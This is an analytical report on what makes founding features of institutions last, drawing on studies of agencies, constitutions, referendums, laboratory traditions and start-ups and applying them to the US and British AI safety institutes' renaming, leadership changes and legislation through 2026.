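Assuming that a constitution faces the same risk of ending every year simplifies the arithmetic but is probably wrong. Ginsburg told the University of Illinois News Bureau that there was "a lot of infant mortality" among constitutions. In I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions Like Marriage?*, Elkins compares the deaths of constitutions with divorces and charts the risk at each age.

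Agencies show a similar pattern. Lewis's fitted curve implies that an agency created by executive action, with none of the protective features, faces a yearly risk of termination of about 9 percent at age two, 6 percent at ten and 3 percent at thirty. The American AI institute is therefore near the age at which such agencies are most at risk, although the exact age depends on the mathematical form Lewis chose for the curve.

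Carpenter and Lewis (2004) suggest in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians who are unsure about a new agency may wait before closing it. Closure is expensive and cannot be undone, and failures are so rare that politicians learn only a little from each one about how good the agency is. On this account, the risk of closure should be low at first, rise as evidence of failure builds up, and fall again among agencies that have proved themselves.

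The average risk of closure can fall as institutions age even if none of them becomes safer, because the fragile ones tend to close first. A falling risk is therefore not enough to show increasing returns. Suppose half of all new agencies face a 15 percent risk of closing each year and the other half face 2 percent, for an average of 8.5 percent. After ten years, about 20 percent of the fragile agencies and 82 percent of the sturdy ones remain, so the average risk among the survivors is only about 4.5 percent, though no agency's own risk has changed. Lewis tested for such hidden differences among his agencies and found no clear sign of them, but researchers who see only that old institutions rarely close can't tell whether institutions become safer with age or the fragile ones have already closed.

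#### Why a flexible constitution may last longer

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) argue in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* that constitutions should last longer if they are more flexible, inclusive and specific than average. Flexibility means people can adjust the constitution without replacing it. Inclusion means many groups take part in making it and have a stake in keeping it. A specific constitution covers many subjects in detail, so the parties have already settled more of their disagreements and can recognise a breach more easily.

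Their theory treats a constitution as a bargain that the parties may want to renegotiate when circumstances change. They can amend it or replace it, and will compare the effort each takes. Suppose a change is worth 10 units of effort to a powerful coalition, an amendment takes 6 and a new constitution takes 9. The coalition will amend. If a supermajority rule raises the effort needed for an amendment to 12, the coalition will replace the constitution instead, because doing so still leaves it better off by 1. If replacement took more than 10, the same rule would prevent any change.

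The US Constitution does not fit the theory. It is short, hard to amend and written by a narrow group, yet it is the oldest still in force. Elkins and colleagues compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who smoked for most of her life and died at 122. They are right that one exception does not overturn a general pattern, but it shows that a constitution can lack all three features and still last more than two centuries.

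A constitution's flexibility is also difficult to judge from its text. Across 790 past and present constitutions, the formal rules for amendment did not reliably predict how often amendments passed. A country's political habits may matter more, in which case founders can't create flexibility just by writing an easy amendment procedure. The evidence on inclusion has the same problem as the evidence on protection from the president. A constitution that many groups helped to write probably began with wide agreement, which might have kept the peace under a different text.

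How long a constitution lasts depends on events as well as design. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutional orders, and they theorise that ambitious executives are a principal threat.

Agencies last longer when they are protected against interference, while constitutions last longer when people can change them. Despite this apparent conflict, both may last because the people able to end them can usually accept what they do. The features Lewis studied restrain the president but leave Congress able to change the agency. Easy amendment likewise lets a broad coalition get what it wants without destroying the constitution.

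### Laws that barely passed

Close referendums help separate a rule's effect from the support behind it, because a measure that gets 50.5 percent of the vote is about as popular as one that gets 49.5 percent. Researchers can therefore use a regression discontinuity like Dell's in Peru, but with the vote share needed to pass as the cutoff.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used this method on more than 800 US state policies put to close votes since 1900. He counted a vote as close if it fell within 2.5 points of the passing mark, and a policy as surviving if it or a version of it was still operative. In the abstract printed in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), he estimates that passing a referendum raises the chance that the policy is in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points.

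After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the policies that failed became law later, mostly within a few decades of the vote. The 40-point gap already accounts for these later adoptions and for repeals of policies that passed.

Second attempts are common. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found that places where a local proposal to buy land for conservation barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed. If nobody else would try again, winning the first vote should matter more than the 40-point estimate suggests. Freitas-Groff estimates that the effect of a successful campaign in that case is around 60 points, though the calculation needs a stronger assumption about how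 repeated attempts work.

#### Why nobody reopens the question

The usual explanation for why policies last is that they create their own supporters. Coate and Morris (1995) formalize this in *Policy Persistence*. In their model, people who benefit from a policy make choices that depend on it, such as moving into a protected industry, and are then willing to pay more to keep it. A government may end up with a series of policies that leaves everyone worse off than another it could have followed. This is close to Pierson's account of increasing returns.

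Freitas-Groff looked for signs that people changed their minds after a policy passed, or that policies built their own support over time, and found little evidence of either. The explanation that fits his data best is that people stop paying attention. A question reaches the ballot when somebody cares unusually strongly about it. A few years later, interest has usually returned to a normal level, and nobody wants the expense of another campaign. A policy that passed therefore stays in force, and one that failed stays unenacted. Stanford IRiSS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a summary of his dissertation, presents this explanation as a model in which political interest varies over time, and concludes that many policies are out of line with what is best for society.

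Formal barriers seem to matter less. The results were similar whether states made it easy or hard to put a question on the ballot, and whether or not they required more than a simple majority. Policies with a large estimated effect on the budget lasted about as long as those with a small one, which counts against the idea that the laws that survive are just unimportant ones that nobody notices.

He found that policies persisted somewhat less when people were likely to care more about them after the vote. AI laws may be among these, at least where they concern matters such as jobs or children's use of chatbots. A technical definition or reporting duty in the same law may get almost no attention after it passes, and his finding suggests it should last longer than the provisions people argued about.

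The results are less clear for laws whose terms legislators can bargain over. Freitas-Groff found a broadly similar pattern in smaller samples of state legislation, acts of Congress and referendums abroad. In Congress, however, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, and something similar happened with taxes. A government can prohibit a practice or leave it legal, but it can set a reporting threshold almost anywhere. Winning a vote on such a threshold may therefore have a smaller long-run effect.

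In a later version of the paper, he used a simulation to study policies with more than 55 percent support. The effect of passing one was about a quarter smaller after 100 years, since popular policies are more likely to become law eventually anyway. The effect is still large compared with those in the colonial research, and it rests on a much better comparison. It shows that a decision can keep a rule in force for generations, though the rule may still drift away from what its supporters intended.

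### Bodies that exist but do little

In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced more than 500 international organisations that governments had created since 1815 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist by 2015. Her count measures only whether an organisation still exists, and one can survive while doing very little.

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray examined whether international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 were active, as well as whether they still existed. About 52 percent were alive and functioning, and about 10 percent were essentially dead. The remaining 38 percent were what she called zombies, organisations that kept up some activity but made no progress towards their goals. Zombies therefore made up more than two in five of the organisations that had not died.

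Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract talented staff and make policy with some independence from their member governments. A founding treaty may affect both by setting the secretariat's powers and pay. But governments that want an organisation to work are also more likely to fund it well and let it act independently, so good staff may be a result of that support.

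Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra tested founding design more directly in *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (2021), using 150 organisations over two centuries. Secretariat size was the only feature that significantly predicted whether an organisation survived. A large staff can look for new tasks, find allies in member states and adapt its programmes when governments lose interest. Treaty flexibility clauses, which are meant to help an organisation cope with shocks, had no significant effect.

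This differs from the finding on constitutions, but the two may concern different kinds of flexibility. A flexibility clause in a treaty often lets one member opt out of a duty or leave, which does not help the others adapt the organisation, whereas a constitutional amendment changes the rules for everyone. The result on staff is also hard to attribute to founding conditions, because a secretariat can grow for decades after the treaty comes into force. An organisation that governments value will have more staff and last longer, even if the staff do nothing to prolong its life.

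The comparison with international secretariats suggests that the American institute, with a few dozen employees, is somewhat vulnerable. But a large staff can play governments against each other only if it answers to several, as international secretariats do, and the institute answers to one.

### Founding features and survival

Except for those based on close votes, these studies compare institutions whose founders chose the design. The last column shows how much of the link political support could explain. The multipliers for agencies come from Lewis's coefficients.

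| Founding feature | Evidence | Link with survival | Could support explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a close vote | Freitas-Groff, US state policies | Over 40 points more likely to be in force up to 100 years later | Largely ruled out, since winning and losing policies had almost equal support |
| Creation by statute | Lewis, US agencies | Expected life about 1.6 times as long | Yes. A law needs a majority at the start |
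| Limits on one party's share of leaders | Lewis | About 3.2 times as long, with a wide range | Yes. Both parties may already want the agency |
| Fixed terms for leaders | Lewis | About 1.5 times as long, but possibly no effect | Yes |
| Freedom from White House budget review | Lewis | About 4.1 times as long, with a wide range | Yes, and some agencies gained it after their founding |
| A board in place of a single head | Lewis | About half as long | Possibly. Founders may choose boards where they disagree |
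| Many groups involved in the founding | Elkins and colleagues, constitutions | Longer | Very likely. Wide participation is itself a sign of support |
| Ease of amendment | Elkins and colleagues; Debre and Dijkstra, international bodies | Longer for constitutions, no clear effect for international bodies | Partly. Political habits affect how easily amendments pass |
| Detailed text | Elkins and colleagues | Longer | Partly. Parties willing to settle details may already cooperate well |
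| Large staff | Debre and Dijkstra | Longer | Very likely, and the staff may have grown after the founding |

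## Laboratory groups and start-up firms

Popular support, rather than legal protection itself, may explain why legally protected agencies last longer. Experimenters can rule out explanations of this kind by assigning founding conditions at random. Laboratory groups are tiny and short-lived, but they can go through several generations of members in an afternoon. Start-ups are a more realistic test because their founders hire staff and risk real money, but they also choose their own starting conditions.

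### Planting a tradition

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published an experiment on how long a false belief survives in a group. They used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People judging alone usually said it moved about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell put newcomers into groups of two to four that included confederates, who claimed it moved 15 or 16 inches. After each round a newcomer replaced one member, and this continued for several rounds after the last confederate had left.

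The first newcomers gave greatly exaggerated estimates. The exaggeration persisted for four or five replacements after the last confederate left, and then the estimates returned to normal. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone cannot preserve an arbitrary tradition, because each newcomer also looks at the light and moves the estimate a little towards what they see.

A simple model shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose each generation keeps a share *w* of the gap between the planted estimate and the natural one. If the gap starts at 12 inches, then after *n* generations it is

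12 × wⁿ.

After five generations, only 2 inches remain if *w* is 0.7, but more than 9 inches remain if it is 0.95. A modest difference in how much newcomers trust their predecessors therefore has a large effect on how long a founding belief lasts.

Beliefs fade sooner when they are further from what people see. Mark MacNeil and Muzafer Sherif (1976) planted more and less extreme estimates of the same illusion, and the more extreme ones faded faster. Usefulness also affects what lasts. Karl Weick and David Gilfillan (1971) taught groups one of two strategies for a coordination task. Later generations kept the simple strategy and soon dropped the complicated one.

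The sociologist Lynne Zucker suspected that Jacobs and Campbell's tradition faded because newcomers saw it only as other people's opinion. In her 1977 experiment, pairs judged the same illusion, and the newcomer in one pair became the experienced member of the next. She told some participants nothing about their partner's position and told others that they were part of an organisation. In a third condition, the experienced member also held a named office and operated the light.

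The planted judgement was passed down three generations most faithfully when it came from the office-holder and least when it came from an ordinary partner. People who learned it from an office-holder were also harder to talk out of it. In a later review, Zucker (1987) described institutional patterns as rule-like and embedded in formal structures that do not depend on particular people. Her experiment supports the idea that such a structure can strengthen a belief without reward or punishment. However, participants may simply have assumed that the person in charge of the light knew more about it.

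*Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024), a theoretical study, helps explain why the unsupported tradition faded. It finds that copying the majority cannot reliably keep an arbitrary tradition stable when people share a bias against it. Groups can maintain different traditions if their members actively reinforce the local norm, and each group's starting point then affects where it ends up.

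An inherited message can also change as people pass it on. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025), people retold short stories about an imaginary island in chains of four generations. One story began with the fact that purple berries were poisonous to one kind of creature. Across 368 completed chains, the experimenters found that retelling such stories could produce new norms. Advice in a founding document might likewise become an obligation as later staff repeat it.

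Unlike staff at a real institution, participants in these tasks usually have no career, budget or legal duty at stake, and they can't amend the rules or recruit allies. With the illusion, every newcomer can also check the inherited belief within seconds. Staff at a testing institute may wait years to learn whether a method misses dangerous models, so a poor founding method could last longer there than a false estimate did in the laboratory.

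### Adding members without losing the standard

Large groups of strangers find it very hard to settle on a demanding standard. The economist Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, tested whether a small group could establish one and keep it while growing. Each person chose a level of effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned, in dollars,

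0.20 + 0.20 × lowest choice in the group − 0.10 × own choice.

If everyone chooses 7, each member earns 90 cents. A member who chooses 7 loses 30 cents if anyone else chooses 1, while choosing 1 guarantees 30 cents. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only when there is at least an even chance that all of them will choose 7. A member with one partner must therefore be at least 50 percent sure that the partner will choose 7, while a member with eleven partners who choose independently must be about 94 percent sure of each one, since 0.94^11 is roughly one half.

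As expected from this arithmetic, effort collapsed in large groups. In all five groups that started with 12 people, the lowest choice fell to 1. Weber then started nine groups with two people each and expanded them to 12, almost always adding one person at a time. Newcomers could see the lowest choice from every earlier round. Three of these groups kept everyone at 7 throughout their growth and for at least two rounds at full size. Two others stayed at 3 or higher for at least two rounds at full size, and the other four collapsed.

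Newcomers needed to know the group's history. In three more groups that grew at a similar pace, newcomers joined without seeing the earlier results, and all three groups had collapsed by the time they reached eight members. The statistical evidence is weak because there were so few groups. When Weber counted each group as one observation, one-sided tests gave p-values of about 0.10 for the comparison with groups that started large and 0.07 for the comparison with groups that grew without the history.

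All 12 growing groups grew slowly, so the experiment is better evidence for the effect of teaching newcomers the group's history than for the effect of slow growth. Weber reports a separate experiment in which four participants acted as managers and decided when to add people. All four grew their groups too fast at first, and effort fell. Two started again, grew more slowly, and reached 12 members with everyone choosing at least 6 or 7. Groups can also learn to expect decline. In one original session, the lowest choice repeatedly dropped by one when somebody joined, and members began lowering their choices in advance.

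Letting people choose their groups may make growth easier. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, participants in a similar game could leave their group or merge it with another. Large, high-effort groups became the norm in most of the experimental communities, and people who at first doubted the standard came to follow it.

Both experiments use coordination games, in which nobody gains by making less effort if everyone else is making the maximum. A safety team in a company may face a harder problem, because a manager can gain from skipping a test even when everyone else runs theirs. A founding standard that survives growth in Weber's game might not survive when people can gain by breaking it.

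### Founders' plans in Silicon Valley

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied fewer than 200 young technology firms from 1994 onwards. Researchers asked each founder what model they had in mind when they started the company, and asked the current chief executive what model they had in mind now. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) explains that the team sorted the answers by why staff would stay, how the firm would choose them, and how it would control their work. Of the 36 possible combinations, five coherent ones stood out.

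The last column of the table uses data on 156 firms from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006).

| Founder's model | Why staff stay | Whom the firm hires | How it controls work | Firms with the same model later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the skills for the job | Peers and shared culture | 25 of 49 |
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 6 of 13 |
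| Commitment | A sense of belonging | People who fit the culture | Peers and shared culture | 7 of 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the skills for the job | Formal procedures | 5 of 8 |
| Autocracy | Pay | People with the skills for the job | Direct supervision | 3 of 5 |

The other 70 founders had less common combinations, a large share for a classification meant to capture how founders think. The researchers also defaulted to engineering when an answer was unclear, so some firms classified as engineering may have had no clear model.

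About 40 percent of the 156 firms had moved to a different category by the time of the interviews, when the typical firm was about six years old. Hannan and colleagues count changes in nearly half of the firms in their main analysis, probably because they include moves between the less common combinations. Twelve of the 49 engineering firms had become bureaucracies, but none of the 11 commitment firms had.

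The founder's plan was much more likely to last while a founder was still in charge. Baron and colleagues found no change on any of the three dimensions in 64 percent of firms that a founder still ran, but in only 24 percent of those with another chief executive. Some of what looks like an imprint may therefore just reflect the founder's continued presence.

*Building the iron cage* (1999), an earlier study from the project, provides better evidence of an imprint. Firms whose founders had a bureaucratic model later relied more on managers and administrators than otherwise similar firms did, especially firms whose founders had a commitment model. Firms with a higher proportion of women in their first year became less bureaucratic. Baron and colleagues point out that the founder's model predicted how many administrators a firm had, while the current chief executive's model did not. This also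 makes it less likely that founders had simply adjusted their memories to fit the present.

#### What happened when the model changed

Firms that abandoned the founder's model lost more of their staff. Baron and colleagues had usable data on turnover from 101 firms, where an average of about 13 percent of employees left each year. In their simplest calculation,

√(annual turnover in percent) = 2.594 + 0.66 × dimensions changed.

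A firm with no changes has a predicted turnover of 2.594², or 6.7 percent. A firm that changed on all three dimensions has a predicted turnover of (2.594 + 1.98)², or 20.9 percent, 14 points higher. Baron and colleagues understate the difference as 3.9 points because they squared the 1.98 by itself. The effect of changing the model was only slightly weaker when they controlled for a firm's age, size and industry.

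The employees who left seem to have been the long-serving ones. For each dimension that changed, the share of staff who had been there at least five years was about 5 percentage points lower, even after allowing for recent turnover. But the firms could not say exactly when their models had changed, so high turnover might sometimes have prompted a new model.

Hannan and colleagues addressed the timing problem by following 154 firms after the interviews, until June 2001. They counted 28 failures, including sales of companies close to collapse. Firms that had already changed their model were about three times as likely to fail in any given month as those that had not. With so few failures, the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 9. Bringing in an outside chief executive without changing the model had no clear effect on failure.

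No firm founded on the commitment model failed, but this is weak evidence that the model protects a company. If 11 firms each had the average 18 percent chance of failing, all of them would survive about one time in nine by luck.

### Why founders chose different models

Founders picked models that suited their plans, so the later differences between firms may come from those plans. In the Stanford data, 42 percent of medical technology and research firms began with the star model, compared with under 2 percent of the others. One founder who expected rapid growth wrote an employee handbook in the company's first year and set up procedures fit for a much larger firm. If such a company later employs many administrators, the founder's ambition may explain both the early bureaucracy and the later one. Burton has studied what leads founders to choose one model over another.

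Changes of model are not random either. According to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), firms sometimes tightened controls because investors demanded it during a financial crisis, and Hannan said that changes in how firms manage employees are frequently a way to cut costs. A company may change its model because it is running out of money, and then fail for the same reason.

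Hannan and colleagues controlled for revenue, industry and venture capital, and found no other significant predictors of a change. The earlier study found that layoffs and legal or financial trouble did not account for the link with turnover. These checks make it less plausible that the results simply reflect failing firms, but revenue is a crude measure of how much cash a young company has left. The sample also left out firms that had closed before the researchers arrived or had never reached ten employees, so it can't show how founding models affected the earliest failures.

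There is therefore fairly good evidence that changing a founding model disrupts staff, but more tentative evidence that it causes companies to fail. A government body may survive such disruption more easily because it can replace the people who leave as long as its budget continues.

### Roles, turnover and growth

The experiments and the start-ups both suggest that a formal position can help a practice outlast the person who began it. Zucker's participants trusted the holder of an office, and the start-ups coped better with a new chief executive than with new terms of employment. But most firms led by a non-founder had changed their terms of employment, so a position does not protect a founding practice from its next holder. In Zucker's experiment, the office strengthened whatever estimate its holder gave, so a new director with different aims could benefit from the same authority.

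The laboratory and start-up studies agree more closely on staff turnover. Traditions in the laboratory depended on experienced members overlapping with newcomers, and the start-ups that changed most had fewer long-serving employees left to teach the old ways. Half the original staff would be gone in about five years at the average turnover of 13 percent a year, and in a little over two years at 26 percent. A new mandate should therefore change an institution's habits much more if it also drives out the original staff.

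The laboratory and start-up findings overlap less on speed of growth. Weber's results support giving newcomers time to learn the existing standard, but Baron and colleagues found no consistent link between a start-up's growth and its turnover. Fast growth still reduces the founding staff's share of the organisation, even if turnover doesn't rise. With 13 percent annual turnover, the original employees make up 76 percent of an organisation after two years if it stays the same size, but only 19 percent if it doubles each year. At that pace, which some AI companies have matched or exceeded, most people would be learning the founding culture from colleagues who had only recently joined.

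## Government AI safety institutes since 2023

The US AI Safety Institute has stayed small, so rapid growth has not diluted its founding staff, but its directors have each served only briefly and its mandate has changed. Britain's institute has had more money and has kept more of its early work. The European Union and Japan founded comparable bodies a few months later and have not renamed them. The changes governments have already made to these young institutions suggest which founding features are easy to alter.

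### The American institute's first year

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, set up the American institute inside NIST without an act of Congress. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had told NIST to write guidelines for testing advanced AI, and the institute was meant to do much of that work. It could start quickly because it used NIST's existing powers to hire scientists, sign research agreements with companies and publish voluntary guidance. Congress acknowledged it only through the budget, allowing it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024.

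The US institute also gained some protection from relying on NIST's powers. When President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, the institute carried on because those powers came from older statutes.

During 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute appointed its first director, formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups, and reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. In November it added the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired the taskforce, and the first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories took part. The members planned to develop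 tests together and to attack models to find their weaknesses, in fields ranging from nuclear and biological weapons to critical infrastructure.

National security was therefore a large part of the institute's work before Trump returned to office. The taskforce continued after the change of government, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

### New names and a new mandate

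The change of government affected the consortium before the institute was renamed. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised research agreement. The new version no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and it included a request that members reduce "ideological bias" in models. In June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and rewrote its mandate.

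FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's primary role as "more or less the same", since it would still test models, help to develop voluntary standards and act as industry's contact in the government. This fairly described its functions on the day of the announcement, but could not cover what the centre would choose to test or whom it would tell about the results.

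Over the following year the centre expanded its testing. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release. The centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. NIST also lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI systems when the government buys them. The founding announcement had not included this work.

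The centre's choice of subjects reflects its new 2025 mandate, under which it assesses adversaries' systems and the state of international competition. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. These reports served both purposes.

Its technical guidance shows more continuity across the change of government. In July 2024 the institute published AI 800-1, a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. After being renamed, the centre continued the series. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by the end of March 2026 on AI 800-2, which aims to make automated tests of language models valid, transparent and reproducible. AI 800-3 dealt with the statistics of such tests, and AI 800-4 with monitoring AI systems after release.

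The consortium got a new name in May 2026, and NIST now describes its focus as AI innovation and adoption. Its six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation, much as several of the original five working groups did. Again the stated purpose changed more than the technical activity.

The "super intelligence" in the centre's latest name came from the September 2026 order to all departments and had little to do with the centre itself. On its reworded *Super intelligence* page, NIST still promises guidance on "trustworthy and responsible" technologies, a phrase from its AI work under Biden.

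### Directors, publications and the White House

The centre's leadership has been much less steady than its guidance. An Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026 reported that the centre hired a director in April and fired that person within days. A replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, and other staff have left. If founding habits depend on experienced people teaching newcomers, this turnover should weaken them.

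The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The story contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles, publish the results and set national standards. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, was among those asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

The centre has continued to publish guidance, however. In October it joined the NSA, the electronic intelligence agency, and others in advising organisations on how to prepare for AI-related incidents. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Outsiders can therefore still learn from the centre how it thinks a test should work,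 but no longer how a given model performed, which they would need to know to hold a developer or the centre to account.

It has also become less clear who directs the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which would have been around the time the centre hired and lost its director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The centre formally remains part of Commerce, despite the informal reporting line to the White House.

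#### Would closeness help?

Some observers think the new arrangement could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. This is quite plausible, because the White House now makes the main decisions about advanced AI, and a unit with $10 million a year and no permanent director has little influence on them without close ties to the White House. Britain's experience offers some support for this view. Its institute grew out of a taskforce whose chair reported directly to the prime minister, which brought money and access.

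But Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, already wanted the taskforce to succeed, which may explain both its direct line to him and its funding. An institute close to a leader who cares less about testing might get neither. By November the American centre's allocation was still $10 million.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The centre has stopped publishing results, which is consistent with that fear, but nobody has shown that the White House caused the change. Influence based on informal closeness is also fragile, because it depends on who holds two or three posts. Lewis's account of why agencies close suggests that, in the longer term, an agency that follows each president may lose the support of Congress. So far the centre has kept that support, and some members of Congress want to establish it in law.

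### A statute with an end date

In June 2026, U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) with sponsors from both parties. The bill would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST by statute. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later and sent it to the full House. It has not become law, and if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

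MeriTalk traces the idea behind the bill to a bipartisan House task force on AI in the previous Congress, and Obernolte had a similar bill in 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* gives that bill's purpose as leadership in research, development and evaluation "of the robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The 2026 version has nearly the same sentence but omits those three qualities. But House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that the committee adopted and then amended, still has "advancement and reliability", words from the 2024 bill's title, in a heading. Its entry for the table of contents uses the centre's 2025 name rather than the one the bill would give it.

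The substance would fix some features of the present centre and leave others open:

| Feature | What the committee's text provides |
|---|---|
| Place | Inside NIST, though the secretary may study moving the centre or making it a separate agency of the department |
| Director | Appointed by the commerce secretary, with no fixed term |
| Testing | Voluntary agreements, covering classified as well as unclassified tests |
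| Results | The director may publish them but does not have to |
| Companies' information | Secret unless the company agrees, and no government may use it to regulate that company |
| Powers | No authority to make or enforce rules |
| White House | The director may send advice straight to the National Security Council and the science office |
| Money | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
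| End date | Five years after the bill becomes law |

The bill's end date matters most for how long the centre lasts. An ordinary statute protects an agency because closing it takes another law, but the centre's legal basis under this bill would expire after five years unless another law extended it. The bill also lacks the other protections Lewis studied, such as fixed terms for an agency's leaders. It would stop a secretary from abolishing the centre before the end date, but a president could still control the centre through appointments.

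An end date would also have the advantage of forcing Congress to review the centre's tasks in the early 2030s. The field changes so fast that the current definitions may be badly out of date by then. Freitas-Groff's work on referendums suggests that, without such a prompt, people tend to stop paying attention to a settled policy.

Funding was harder to agree on than the centre's existence. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. He also withdrew an attempt to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially paid technical experts. The $20 million is a ceiling, since Congress decides each year how much to provide. The full amount would double the centre's present budget, bringing it to about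 a quarter of the British institute's.

The committee's amendments added work on standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their outputs, and work on trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. A proposal for child safety assessments failed. Loss of control and interpretability are older concerns of AI safety researchers, so parts of the founding agenda may return under a law whose statement of purpose no longer contains the word "safety".

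The centre could also gain a statute through the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a congressional discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that includes a section on the centre. But the draft would also override many state AI laws. Overriding those laws is far more contentious than establishing a testing unit, so combining the two in one bill could delay both.

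### Voluntary testing that companies may not be free to refuse

The American institute began with voluntary agreements, and both its present mandate and the House bill keep them. Events in 2026 made "voluntary" a less accurate description. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, has a section on the secure deployment of the most advanced models. The secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security lead this work, two of them through the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Under the framework the order called for, developers can give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

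CBS News reported in September that the White House had completed the framework in August but had not published it. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, argues that the Trump administration is in practice licensing AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

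The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, because a developer that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market will think hard before refusing a test. Still, this system has no published rules, whereas a normal licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. That makes it easier for the next administration to abandon than a licensing law, and harder for outsiders to judge.

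The centre's part in this is uncertain. Reuters describes it as playing a role in the framework, but its published NIST mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the agencies named in the order may do the more sensitive tests themselves. If so, the most important testing could move away from the centre even if it keeps its mandate and budget. The September 2026 White House accord adds further voluntary promises by companies, but the administration has not explained how it will check them.

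### Britain drops "safety" and keeps most of the work

The British government acted first. In April 2023 it announced a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots, with an initial £100 million. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the jobs of testing advanced models, doing basic research on safety and sharing information, and ruled out a regulatory role. The government also promised in the paper to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money.

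Like its American counterpart, Britain's AI Safety Institute had no basis in statute, so when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, the new ministers could have closed it without legislation. They kept it, and in November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that he would legislate to give it more independence from ministers and make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding. The government had not introduced a bill to do this by the end of 2025.

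On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle said the institute's work would otherwise stay the same.

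His claim has held up fairly well. The institute went on testing models for dangerous capabilities and for the ability to act without human control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control, which is a safety aim. The same month its researchers, with several universities, released *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an experiment with nearly 77,000 people on what makes chatbots persuasive. A narrow reading of "security" would not have covered that subject. The clearest loss is research on bias, which the institute's work on social effects might otherwise have included.

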